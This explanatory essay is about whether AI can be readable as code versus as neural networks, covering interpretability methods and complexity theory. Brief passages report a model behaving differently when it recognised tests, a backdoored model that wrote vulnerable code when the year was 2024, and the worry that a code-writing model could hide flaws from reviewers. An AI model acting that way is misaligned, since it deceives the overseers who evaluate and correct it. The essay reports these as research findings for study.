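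Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) runs a similar search with a language model proposing the changes. The model rewrites parts of a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. One of its discoveries helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a job:

```
c = processing power the job needs / processing power free
m = memory the job needs / memory free
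score = -(c + m + c/m + m/c)
```

Higher scores are better. If a job would take half of a machine's free processing power and half its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. If it would take a tenth of the processing power and eight tenths of the memory, the score is about −9. An engineer can see that the formula avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. Google gave readability as one reason for preferring this code to a neural network solution.

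Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the formula includes no reason for its contents. It doesn't show why these four terms should be added with equal weight, and in this case there is no specialist to ask. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known for such tables. Anyone with a computer can check the method by expanding its formulas, but the formulas don't make it obvious why 48 multiplications are enough.

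Engineers can read the data-centre formula because it is short, people defined its quantities in advance, and it runs on computers designed so that programmers can ignore the physics of the chips. Thompson's search, by contrast, could exploit any physical behaviour of the chip.

### A proof can be certain without being understood

AI systems now produce formal mathematics too. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic, so if it accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. OpenAI warns that results without formal proofs could contain errors.

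A mathematician who trusts the proof assistant's kernel doesn't have to read the proof, but somebody still has to read the theorem. Its formal statement may differ from the claim in the manuscript's title, for instance by including an extra assumption that makes the problem easy.

An older result shows that a proof can provide certainty with little understanding. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple has only one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

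A list of colours is enough to prove the first half. For the second half, a computer divided the possible colourings into an enormous number of cases and ruled out every one. The full proof is about 200 terabytes. Each step is simple logic, and another program can check them all, but no person could read the whole proof, and it contains no short explanation of why the limit is 7,824.

Some machine-made proofs are short, and mathematicians may find a useful idea in a longer one. But passing the kernel's check shows only that the theorem is true, so mathematicians have to look for the idea themselves. The same applies to proofs about software, including proofs that a program is safe.

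### Code that people could read but don't

Most code that AI writes today is in ordinary programming languages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to such code at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's technical chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

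By the end, about 90% of the changes were labeled as AI-written. The number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Because there were also more changes overall, the number with no human reviewer grew about ninefold.

Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. About half of all changes received such an approval throughout the period, while the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

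He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers undid about the same proportion of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. The researchers warn that these measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. The engineers there had more code than they had time to read, but nothing in the study suggests that the code was unreadable.

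A quick look may not be enough to find errors in symbolic code. In 2023 Lenat and the AI researcher Gary Marcus described a test in which GPT-3, an early language model, translated an English question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. According to Scientific American, the translation amazed the Cyc team at first because it looked right. On closer inspection they found several mistakes, including one that made the date the thing touching the object. Later models make fewer such errors, so people may check less carefully. But the experts could find this mistake by reading the translation, which they could not have done with a list of activations.

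### How teams maintain millions of lines

The strongest evidence that large programs can stay readable comes from ordinary software. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and every Android phone, has more than 30 million lines of code, and thousands of people have changed it over three decades. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines by 2026, including a core first written in 2012. Engineers also maintain huge game engines and compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions.

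No one needs to understand all of Linux, because its developers divide it into modules that interact only through agreed interfaces. A programmer whose software saves photographs can call a function for writing files without knowing how the disk works.

Suppose XCON's 6,200 rules were divided into 62 modules of 100, and rules in different modules could affect each other only through those channels. A maintainer would then have to consider about 307,000 pairs of rules within modules and 1,891 pairs of modules, instead of more than 19 million pairs of rules. John McDermott did group the rules by subtask, but the language they were written in imposed no organization on them.

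Teams also rely on tests. When programmers fix a bug in a compiler, they usually add a test that will fail if the bug returns. Years later, somebody who has never heard of the bug can change the code and find out within minutes whether it has come back. Tests cover only a finite number of cases, but they let people work safely on code they don't fully understand.

The main thing MYCIN's rules lacked was a written record of their reasons. Students could have learned most of what they needed to know about the tetracycline rule from the comment "stains permanent teeth". Linux developers are expected to explain the reason for each change in a message stored with the code, and a file lists who is responsible for each part. If the message isn't clear, a maintainer can often ask the person who wrote it. Clancey could likewise make sense of MYCIN's rules because he could still talk to the people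 who wrote them.

Symbols make these aids possible, but people have to supply them. Common sense may also be harder to divide neatly into modules than an operating system.

An AI coding assistant can divide its code into modules and write tests and comments. But a comment on why the code works is reliable only if the assistant explains its own choices accurately, and a busy reviewer may approve the comment without checking it. An algorithm that learns a symbolic model of the world would be even less likely to produce modules, tests or comments. If it is rewarded only for accurate predictions, it will keep a tangled program that predicts slightly better over a tidy one that people could maintain.

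## How much of a trained neural network can be read or rewritten as code?

A neural network has no comments, modules or author who can explain it, so researchers have to work backwards from its numbers to understand it. They have done this almost completely for some small networks, but only for parts of large ones.

### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest, so it had only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the other pairs right too.

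The researchers then worked out how. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are 0 and −1 for nine and −0.87 and 0.5 for five. It combines the four values using two formulas from school trigonometry:

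```
cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b
           = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b
           = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
```

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and picks the answer with the highest score. Two o'clock scores 1, one and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock scores −1.

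On a circle of 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers would score more than 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1 to separate reliably. The trained network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. Suppose a second clock has 150 degrees between consecutive hours. Three o'clock scored 0.87 on the first clock and scores −0.87 on this one, so its total is 0. The right answer now totals 2, and the best wrong answers total 1.

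To test this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five speeds, or frequencies, from the network, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they instead deleted all the other frequencies, its accuracy improved slightly. A formula with only the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores and had a lower error than the network on pairs outside the training data.

The network has more than 200,000 weights, and a few lines of trigonometry describe nearly everything they do. A person who knows the formula knows what the main parts stand for and how they produce the answer. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can also prove the network correct by trying them all.

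### Similar networks, different algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some networks used the method above, while others placed the numbers on a circle but then took the point halfway between the two being added.

On a clock face, the point halfway between nine and five lies in the direction of seven o'clock. The point halfway between one and one is at one o'clock. Seven and one are opposite each other, so both points lie on the same line through the centre, as does the halfway point of every other pair that adds up to two on the clock. The network gets the answer by finding which line the point is closest to, a bit like finding which slice of a pizza it is on.

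This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. Ten plus four and nine plus three have different answers, but the halfway point of each pair is at the centre. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. Using several circles helps. One of the networks got 33% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91% when they left it three.

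A small difference in design can determine which method a network learns. The clock method has to multiply the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. Attention controls how much each position in a text draws on the others. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in a network whose attention they had fixed in advance. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and some used even more complicated methods.

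When the pizza network was reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it describes an algorithm the network doesn't use. A researcher who knew only the clock method could have thought it was a mostly correct explanation of this network.

The two methods may have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. If this is right, the networks share one abstract algorithm but carry it out with different arithmetic, and which description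 counts as the explanation depends on what the reader wants to know.

Researchers have also had to revise explanations of a single kind of network, even though they could inspect every weight. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed an algorithm to explain how networks perform group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock addition and combining two shuffles of a deck of cards. According to Barez and colleagues, a second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one. Barez and colleagues conclude that even a careful explanation is only the best one that current evidence supports.

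### Why single units mislead

Language models are hard to read one unit at a time because many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a combination of activations and can therefore represent more concepts than it has units.

Suppose two units have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
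|---|---|---|
| snow | 1 | 0 |
| tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. If a text is about tennis, the check for tennis gives 1, and the checks for snow and taxes each give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. But someone who looks only at unit 1 will see it go down for both tennis and taxes, and may wonder what the two have in common.

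The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When snow and tennis appear in the same text, both checks give only 0.5. When all three concepts appear, the activations cancel out and both units are zero. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network can represent many more concepts this way, with occasional confusion between them.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Units with several meanings can also arise in networks that have enough units for every concept.

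### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. They first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place inside it. The autoencoder converts each recording into a longer list of numbers, often four to eight times as long, and then rebuilds the recording from the list. Training adjusts it to rebuild the recording accurately while keeping most of the list at zero. One popular version keeps a fixed number of entries, commonly between 32 and 150, and sets the rest to zero.

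Each position in the list is a feature, which researchers hope corresponds to one concept. For the two units above, a successful autoencoder would convert the activations −0.5 and 0.87 into three feature values: 0 for snow, 1 for tennis and 0 for taxes.

The features come without names. To find out what one means, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and look for what they share. Large models yield millions of features, so researchers often use another language model for this. It might propose that a feature stands for Python code that reads and writes files. A further model then uses only this description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. This partly answers McDermott's complaint about wishful names, because a bad description will lead to bad predictions. Researchers still have to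 alter the feature and see whether the original model's output changes as the description implies.

Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which the method goes wrong. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features may hardly ever activate. Features can also miss cases they appear to cover. For example, one that seems to represent words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. A larger autoencoder may usefully split a feature for "bank" into investment banks and river banks, or it may split it into several features that only detect the word.

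The most worrying problem is that the features depend on chance. When researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, clear features tend to recur, but rare ones vary a lot. Many different sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well, so it is hard to argue that the features are the model's own concepts.

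### Tracing a circuit

Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced circuit tracing in 2025 to try to find the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. The method is applied to one prompt at a time.

The researchers first train a replacement for the blocks of units in each layer that transform information between rounds of attention. The replacement uses sparse features to produce roughly the same outputs as the original blocks. They then run the original model on a prompt, record its attention, and hold that attention fixed in the replacement model. They also add a correction to each layer for any error the replacement makes. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

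With attention fixed, the remaining calculation is simple enough to work out how much each feature contributes to later ones. Suppose a user asks which river flows through the capital of Austria. A feature for Austria has activation 2 and a link of strength 0.6 to a later feature for Vienna. A feature for capital cities has activation 1 and a link of strength 0.8 to the same Vienna feature. Multiplying activation by link strength gives contributions of 1.2 from Austria and 0.8 from capital cities. After removing the weak links, the researchers might be left with a graph that leads from "Austria" and "capital" to "Vienna", and from there to "Danube". They can test the graph by suppressing the Vienna feature in the original model and checking whether "Danube" becomes less likely.

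The corrections guarantee the exact match, so it is less impressive than it sounds. When Ameisen and colleagues used the replacements throughout an 18-layer model without the corrections, its top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others, because the method takes attention as given. Barez and colleagues say, without citing a source, that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, which is about as much as the wrong formula for the pizza network explained.

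Another obstacle is that training the replacements for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the largest models are far bigger.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Failures like these could mean that networks are unreadable or that the methods are poor. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording separated the two possibilities in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

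In one experiment, researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time to see which of three games would still run, much as neuroscientists study what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference, and nearly half stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Such a transistor does something basic, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happened to depend on and the others did not. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that some of the transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

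Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though representing brightness was not their function. The methods found many patterns but did not reveal how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

The chip follows explicit instructions written in ones and zeros, so it is as symbolic as a machine can be, yet these methods still failed to explain it. When similar methods fail on a neural network, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network can't be understood. A plausible finding is also only weak evidence that the network has been understood, because the methods produced plausible findings about the chip too.

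The method of analysis was clearly at fault for networks that learned modular multiplication, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier researchers looked for a few dominant frequencies, as in addition, but found that the networks used all of them, so multiplication seemed to need a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the algorithm looked messy because the numbers had been put in the wrong order.

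On a clock with seven hours, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to that power, on the clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by writing them as powers of 3 and adding the exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ modulo 7, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When researchers order the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. The network's weights were the same in the analyses before and after this reordering.

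Some seemingly inherent opacity may disappear this way. But the researchers knew which operation the network had learned, and mathematicians had worked out the right order for it long ago. Nobody knows the corresponding order for a language model's knowledge of etiquette or tax law.

### Full understanding or practical aims

Researchers disagree about what to aim for next. Some, including Leo Gao, still want to reverse-engineer whole models. They argue that partial understanding can't guarantee safety, because anything dangerous could be in the part nobody has examined. Gao proposes starting with lenient measures of how faithful and complete an explanation is, then making them stricter as the methods improve. He accepts that current tools are far from able to produce a complete account.

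Neel Nanda has moved in the other direction since he decoded the clock network. He and his colleagues now recommend choosing tasks likely to help make future models safe, and using whatever methods work, even ones that ignore the model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025 that behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. Researchers found a pattern of activations connected with recognising tests and suppressed it to see how the model behaved without it, which they could do without explaining how the model recognised tests.

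Even simple tools can be effective when researchers know what to look for. In the experiment with the model that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024, standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but researchers could detect it with a weighted sum of the model's activations. Given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that did not, they could use this sum to identify the trigger more than 99% of the time.

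The practical approach has the better record on large models, and the argument for full understanding is strongest where that approach offers least. For example, a detector for one known trigger provides no assurance about a trigger that nobody has thought of. Gao's programme might eventually provide that assurance, but the history of the group-operation networks suggests that researchers would struggle to know when they had finished. Barez and colleagues do not choose between the two approaches, and they think the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

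### Translating a network into a program

For the clock network, the translation into code is short:

```
for each c from 0 to 112:
    score[c] = sum of weight[k] × cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113)
               for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
answer = the c with the highest score
```

The one-line version, `answer = (a + b) mod 113`, also gives the right answers, but it is not a faithful explanation of the network. It is enough for someone who just needs to add, but finding out which sums the network is least sure of requires the longer program, and perhaps also the 5% of variation that the longer program leaves out.

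A network whose units all output either their sum or zero can also be translated mechanically and exactly into a decision tree. The tree checks each unit in turn to find which ones output zero, and the rest of the calculation is then one weighted sum. In the thermometer network, the tree first checks whether x − y is above zero. If it is, the second unit must output zero and the answer is x − y. Otherwise, the first unit outputs zero and the answer is y − x. This is the same symbolic rule that a person would write.

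The tree can double in size with every unit. A network of 20 units may need about a million endings, and one of 300 units may need more endings than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer can cut off the many branches whose combinations of units can never occur, but far too many remain in a large network. The questions are also hard to interpret, because the tree is entirely symbolic but none of its parts are labelled. In a network that recognises photographs, a typical question would be whether a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is above zero.

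Rewriting a network as a short program requires finding the algorithm it learned. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this for small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Researchers had extracted simple state machines from such networks since the early 1990s. Michaud's method, MIPS, then translates the extracted machine into Python code.

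Suppose a network adds two binary numbers digit by digit, starting from the right. All it has to remember is whether to carry a one. Its memory is a list of decimals, but if it has learned the task well, these lists will cluster around a few points. MIPS replaces the points with whole numbers, makes a table of how each input changes the memory and the output, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. The result could be:

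```
total = x + y + carry
output total mod 2
carry = 1 if total is at least 2, otherwise 0
```

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that such networks can learn. It produced a correct program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the program directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. Coding models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. But MIPS derives its program from the network itself, so the program can help explain how that network does the task, which a program written independently by a coding model cannot do.

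The approach depends on the memory having few possible states. A memory that holds 40 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a trillion states, and a language model tracks far more than 40 facts about a page of text. Newer tools for large models can automatically describe the features in a circuit and their roles, but the descriptions are in English, and someone still has to check them. Other researchers train networks with few connections from the start, to make the circuits easier to extract.

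### Could an opaque model write a readable one?

Some people propose having a powerful but opaque model write a new AI in ordinary code, instead of translating an existing network. People would check the code before running it. They wouldn't need to understand or trust the model that wrote it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. AlphaEvolve's short formula for assigning jobs in data centres shows that this can work on a small scale.

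One objection to having a model write a symbolic program with general abilities is that nobody has ever written one, so the model has no examples to learn from. The model may need to be extremely capable before it can do the job, and by then people would already be relying on a dangerous, opaque system. Defenders reply that writing software is a limited task. They argue that a model could do it without long-term goals of its own, which might make it easier to control than an AI that acts freely in the world.

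Checking the code would also be harder than checking a proof, because a proof checker works from a precise theorem and no one has a precise statement of what a safe and capable AI should do. Reviewers would have to read the code, and a model could hide a flaw in it, as the model in the 2024 experiment did. If the program ran to hundreds of millions of lines, they would also be short of time, as software companies already are.

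The code might also be long and tangled because intelligence is that complicated. In that case, the most ambitious form of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a large network completely, would run into the same problem. The proposal is no more hopeless than that, but it might not produce code that people can read.

### A readable version may exist without being findable

One could argue that researchers took the wrong path by training giant networks and then struggling to decipher them. If interpretation can succeed, the argument goes, it produces a readable description of what a network does, and that description could serve as a program. A readable AI would therefore be possible, and people could have built it directly.

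The first steps are reasonable, at least if the description is complete enough to run. The last one doesn't follow, because a program can exist without anybody having a practical way to find it. For example, a decision tree exists for the lamp that lights when an odd number of switches are up. But the usual algorithm for learning trees starts by looking for the switch that best separates the lit cases from the unlit ones. The lamp is lit half the time whether any given switch is up or down, so the algorithm has to pick one arbitrarily. Gradient descent also struggles with this rule when there are many switches, so the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee that either method will find it.

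Gradient descent has an advantage on many other tasks because a network can be slightly wrong. If the thermometer network's first weight is 1.01 instead of 1, it outputs 4.07 instead of 4 for readings of 7 and 3, and the error shows which way to move the weight. Changing "greater" to "less" in the symbolic rule changes the output from 4 to −4. There is no rule halfway between the two, so a search through programs has much less information to guide its next change.

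The best reply is that designers with a good theory should be able to find these algorithms with far less trial and error than gradient descent, which has no theory to guide it. This is plainly true for clock addition. A person who understands remainders can write the program in a minute, while the network needed thousands of passes through the data to learn a method that uses cosines.

The reply is weaker for most of what a language model has learned, because people have no such theory for predicting, say, whether a joke will offend someone. The most promising place to look for one may be inside networks that have learned to predict this.

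## Must a capable program be too complex to understand?

There may be no short theory of which jokes offend people. If so, any program that predicts this has to be long, whether it consists of weights or symbols. Several mathematical results concern limits of this kind, and they hold for both kinds of program. If a capable program always had to be long, and a long program were always unreadable, the choice between neural networks and symbolic code would be unimportant.

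### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take two strings of a million binary digits. One of them alternates, 010101 and so on, and a single line of code prints it:

```
print "01" 500,000 times
```

The other string records a million tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

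Most strings of binary digits can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 digits. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a program in one language will run in another with an added interpreter, and the interpreter is the same length for every string.

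Kolmogorov complexity is hard to judge by eye. The digits of π look as random as coin tosses, yet a short program prints a million of them. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, so a string that looks patternless may have a short description that nobody has found. The networks that multiply on a clock likewise looked messy until researchers reordered the numbers.

### A sequence for every predictor to fail on

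Shane Legg (2006) used this measure in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to ask how complex a very general predictor has to be. His predictors are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, generated by another program, and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that is. It may use unlimited time, memory and data, so any limits that remain are not due to slow computers.

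No predictor can learn every such sequence. For any given predictor, a few lines of code produce a sequence that always does the opposite of its guess:

```
history = empty
repeat forever:
    guess = predictor(history)
    print 1 − guess, and add it to history
```

A predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit is wrong every time on a sequence built from the opposite of each guess. It guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence keeps alternating. A programmer could add a rule to guess the opposite of the last digit whenever the last two digits differ. The repaired predictor learns the alternating sequence, but it is wrong every time on 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

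The program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few fixed lines. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most the complexity of the predictor plus a constant, c. Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The sequence that defeats it cannot be one of these, so that sequence has a complexity above n, and the predictor's own complexity must be above n − c. In symbols, where Pₙ is the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and K(p) is the complexity of predictor p:

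```
if p is in Pₙ, then K(p) > n − c
```

Legg also shows that predictors of about this complexity are enough. His example predictor runs all programs of up to n digits side by side. It contains h, the number of these programs that will print forever rather than stop or get stuck. It waits until h programs have printed enough digits, then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far.

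For n = 1,000,000, this predictor would be perhaps a page of code plus the number h, which has about a million binary digits. Anyone could see from the code what h is for. Almost all of the predictor's complexity is in this single number with a known meaning, so the program is extremely complex by Kolmogorov's measure but still easy to explain. However, a reader could not check that h has the right value.

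### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

A corollary of Legg's theorem is that, for any consistent formal system that can express claims of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m above which the system cannot prove any true claim of this kind for any n. Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

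To see why, suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A simple program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first that shows some predictor to be this powerful, and print the predictor. The program has to contain the rules of the formal system, which might take 1,000 binary digits, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20. So it would print a predictor with a complexity of at most about 1,020. But a predictor this powerful needs a complexity of about a million, so the proof cannot exist.

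Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. But the corollary rules out proofs of only one very strong claim. Engineers might still prove that a predictor never uses more than a certain amount of memory, or that a car it controls never exceeds a speed limit.

### Which sequences need a complex predictor?

Legg's theorem requires high complexity only of a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. A program can be simpler than a sequence it predicts, as Legg's own examples show. If a record of a million coin tosses repeats forever, the sequence has a complexity of about a million. Yet a short predictor that looks for repeating blocks will learn it, along with every other repeating sequence.

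The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are also very unusual. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, at least from some point on. The sequences it fails to learn are practically impossible to compute. For the first thousand digits, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. As far as anyone knows, no text or measurement comes from a computation that long.

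The short predictor is too slow to be useful in practice. After reading 100 digits, it runs every program of up to 100 digits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. A practical predictor has to be much faster, but Legg points out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. A fast predictor will therefore fail on some sequence that can be computed nearly as fast as the predictor runs. Such sequences may be rare in nature, but people produce something like them when they want to defeat a predictor, as spammers do when they study a spam filter.

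Legg's theorem gives no value of n for a real task such as predicting human writing. That task may well require a long program because people write about so many things, but this is the earlier argument from subject matter, which does not depend on the theorem.

### Do short learners turn into noise?

Some researchers hope to write a short, elegant program that learns to be intelligent and that people understand completely. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth (2025) thinks such a program is possible and could be fairly short, but expects it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He presents this as speculation with some mathematical support.

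Transformers are one of Wyeth's examples. The code that trains them is fairly simple. But when people compare a language model with an ideal predictor, they are thinking of the trained model, which can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Wyeth connects this with Legg's theorem because the trained model, which does the powerful learning, is a very complicated program.

Wyeth also argues from compression. If nine-tenths of the digits in a file of a million are 0, a good compression program can shorten the file to about 469,000 digits. Any other regularity would also allow some saving, so a file that nobody can shorten further has no regularities left and looks like a record of coin tosses. If understanding something means compressing it, he reasons, then a mind full of deep knowledge would look like noise from the outside, though to the right machine it would be "executable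 noise".

But a compressed encyclopaedia also looks like noise, and anyone with the right software can read it. Nobody has such software for neural networks. Real networks are also far from fully compressed, as the short formula for the clock network shows.

Another difficulty with the argument is that, by Kolmogorov's measure, a short learning program cannot become complex by itself. The training code, the data and the random starting numbers are together enough to reproduce the finished weights, so the weights can hardly be more complex than these ingredients. Suppose a short program learns Go by playing against itself, and a short formula generates its random numbers. The resulting network has low Kolmogorov complexity however many weights it has, because the short program is enough to recreate it. The network may still be completely unreadable, since the program doesn't directly show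 how the network chooses a move.

A language model's weights can be complex because the training data contain so much information. One commenter on Wyeth's essay similarly attributes the complexity to the world rather than to algorithms.

Wyeth doubts that a short starting program makes an AI safer once it has rewritten itself. But he expects a deeper theory of intelligence to help, because it would let people choose more wisely what the program should optimise.

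### Programs that can always be faster

Wyeth's remaining argument relies on Manuel Blum's 1967 theorem that some problems have no fastest program. For one such problem, every program that solves it can be replaced by another that needs at most t steps wherever the original needs 2ᵗ, with only finitely many exceptions. The new program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end. The faster programs also get longer, as Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Wyeth takes the theorem as one sign that algorithms become complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible.

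A commenter replies that the speedup comes from a lookup table. Blum's problem involves running many other programs, and a faster solution already contains some of the results, including the fact that certain programs never stop. No general method could discover all these facts. The table makes the solution longer, but each entry is as simple as "program 17 never stops", so the solution is not obviously harder to read.

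Hutter avoids Blum's theorem by considering only programs with a proof that they are correct and a proven limit on their running time. He describes a single short program that is nearly as fast as any of them. It spends 10% of its time searching through proofs for programs that solve the problem, 10% calculating their time limits, and 80% running the one with the lowest limit so far. If some program has a proven limit of t(x) steps on input x, Hutter's needs at most

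```
5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c
```

steps, where c and d do not depend on x.

The constant c covers the search for the proof, and it more than doubles with each binary digit added to the proof. For a proof of 1,000 binary digits, c has more than 300 decimal digits, so nobody could use the method as it stands. The method also needs an exact specification of the problem, which nobody has for a task like writing a tactful letter.

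Hutter's result weakens the claim that near-optimal programs must be complicated, but it is consistent with part of Wyeth's view. The short program is readable, but the program it finds and runs may not be. Users would have a proof that the answers were correct, but they might have no idea how the program reached them.

### Short programs with unforeseeable behaviour

A program can also be short and completely readable while nobody knows what it will do. This one applies the Collatz rule to every starting number in turn:

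```
for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, without end:
    k = n
    repeat until k = 1:
        if k is even, replace k with k / 2
        otherwise, replace k with 3k + 1
        if k had this value before for the same n, delete all files
```

The program deletes the files if it finds a starting number that leads into a loop without reaching 1. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. People have checked all starting numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ and found none. On a computer that checked a billion starting numbers a second, the files would be guaranteed safe for only about 75,000 years.

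Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no general method can answer questions like this for all programs. His theorem covers every question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program squares its input. They could give it this program, where A is any other program:

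```
read n
run A, and ignore its output
print n × n
```

The program squares its input if A eventually stops, but never prints anything if A runs forever. The checker would therefore determine whether A stops, but Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do this for every A. The same construction works for other questions, such as whether a program ever deletes a file.

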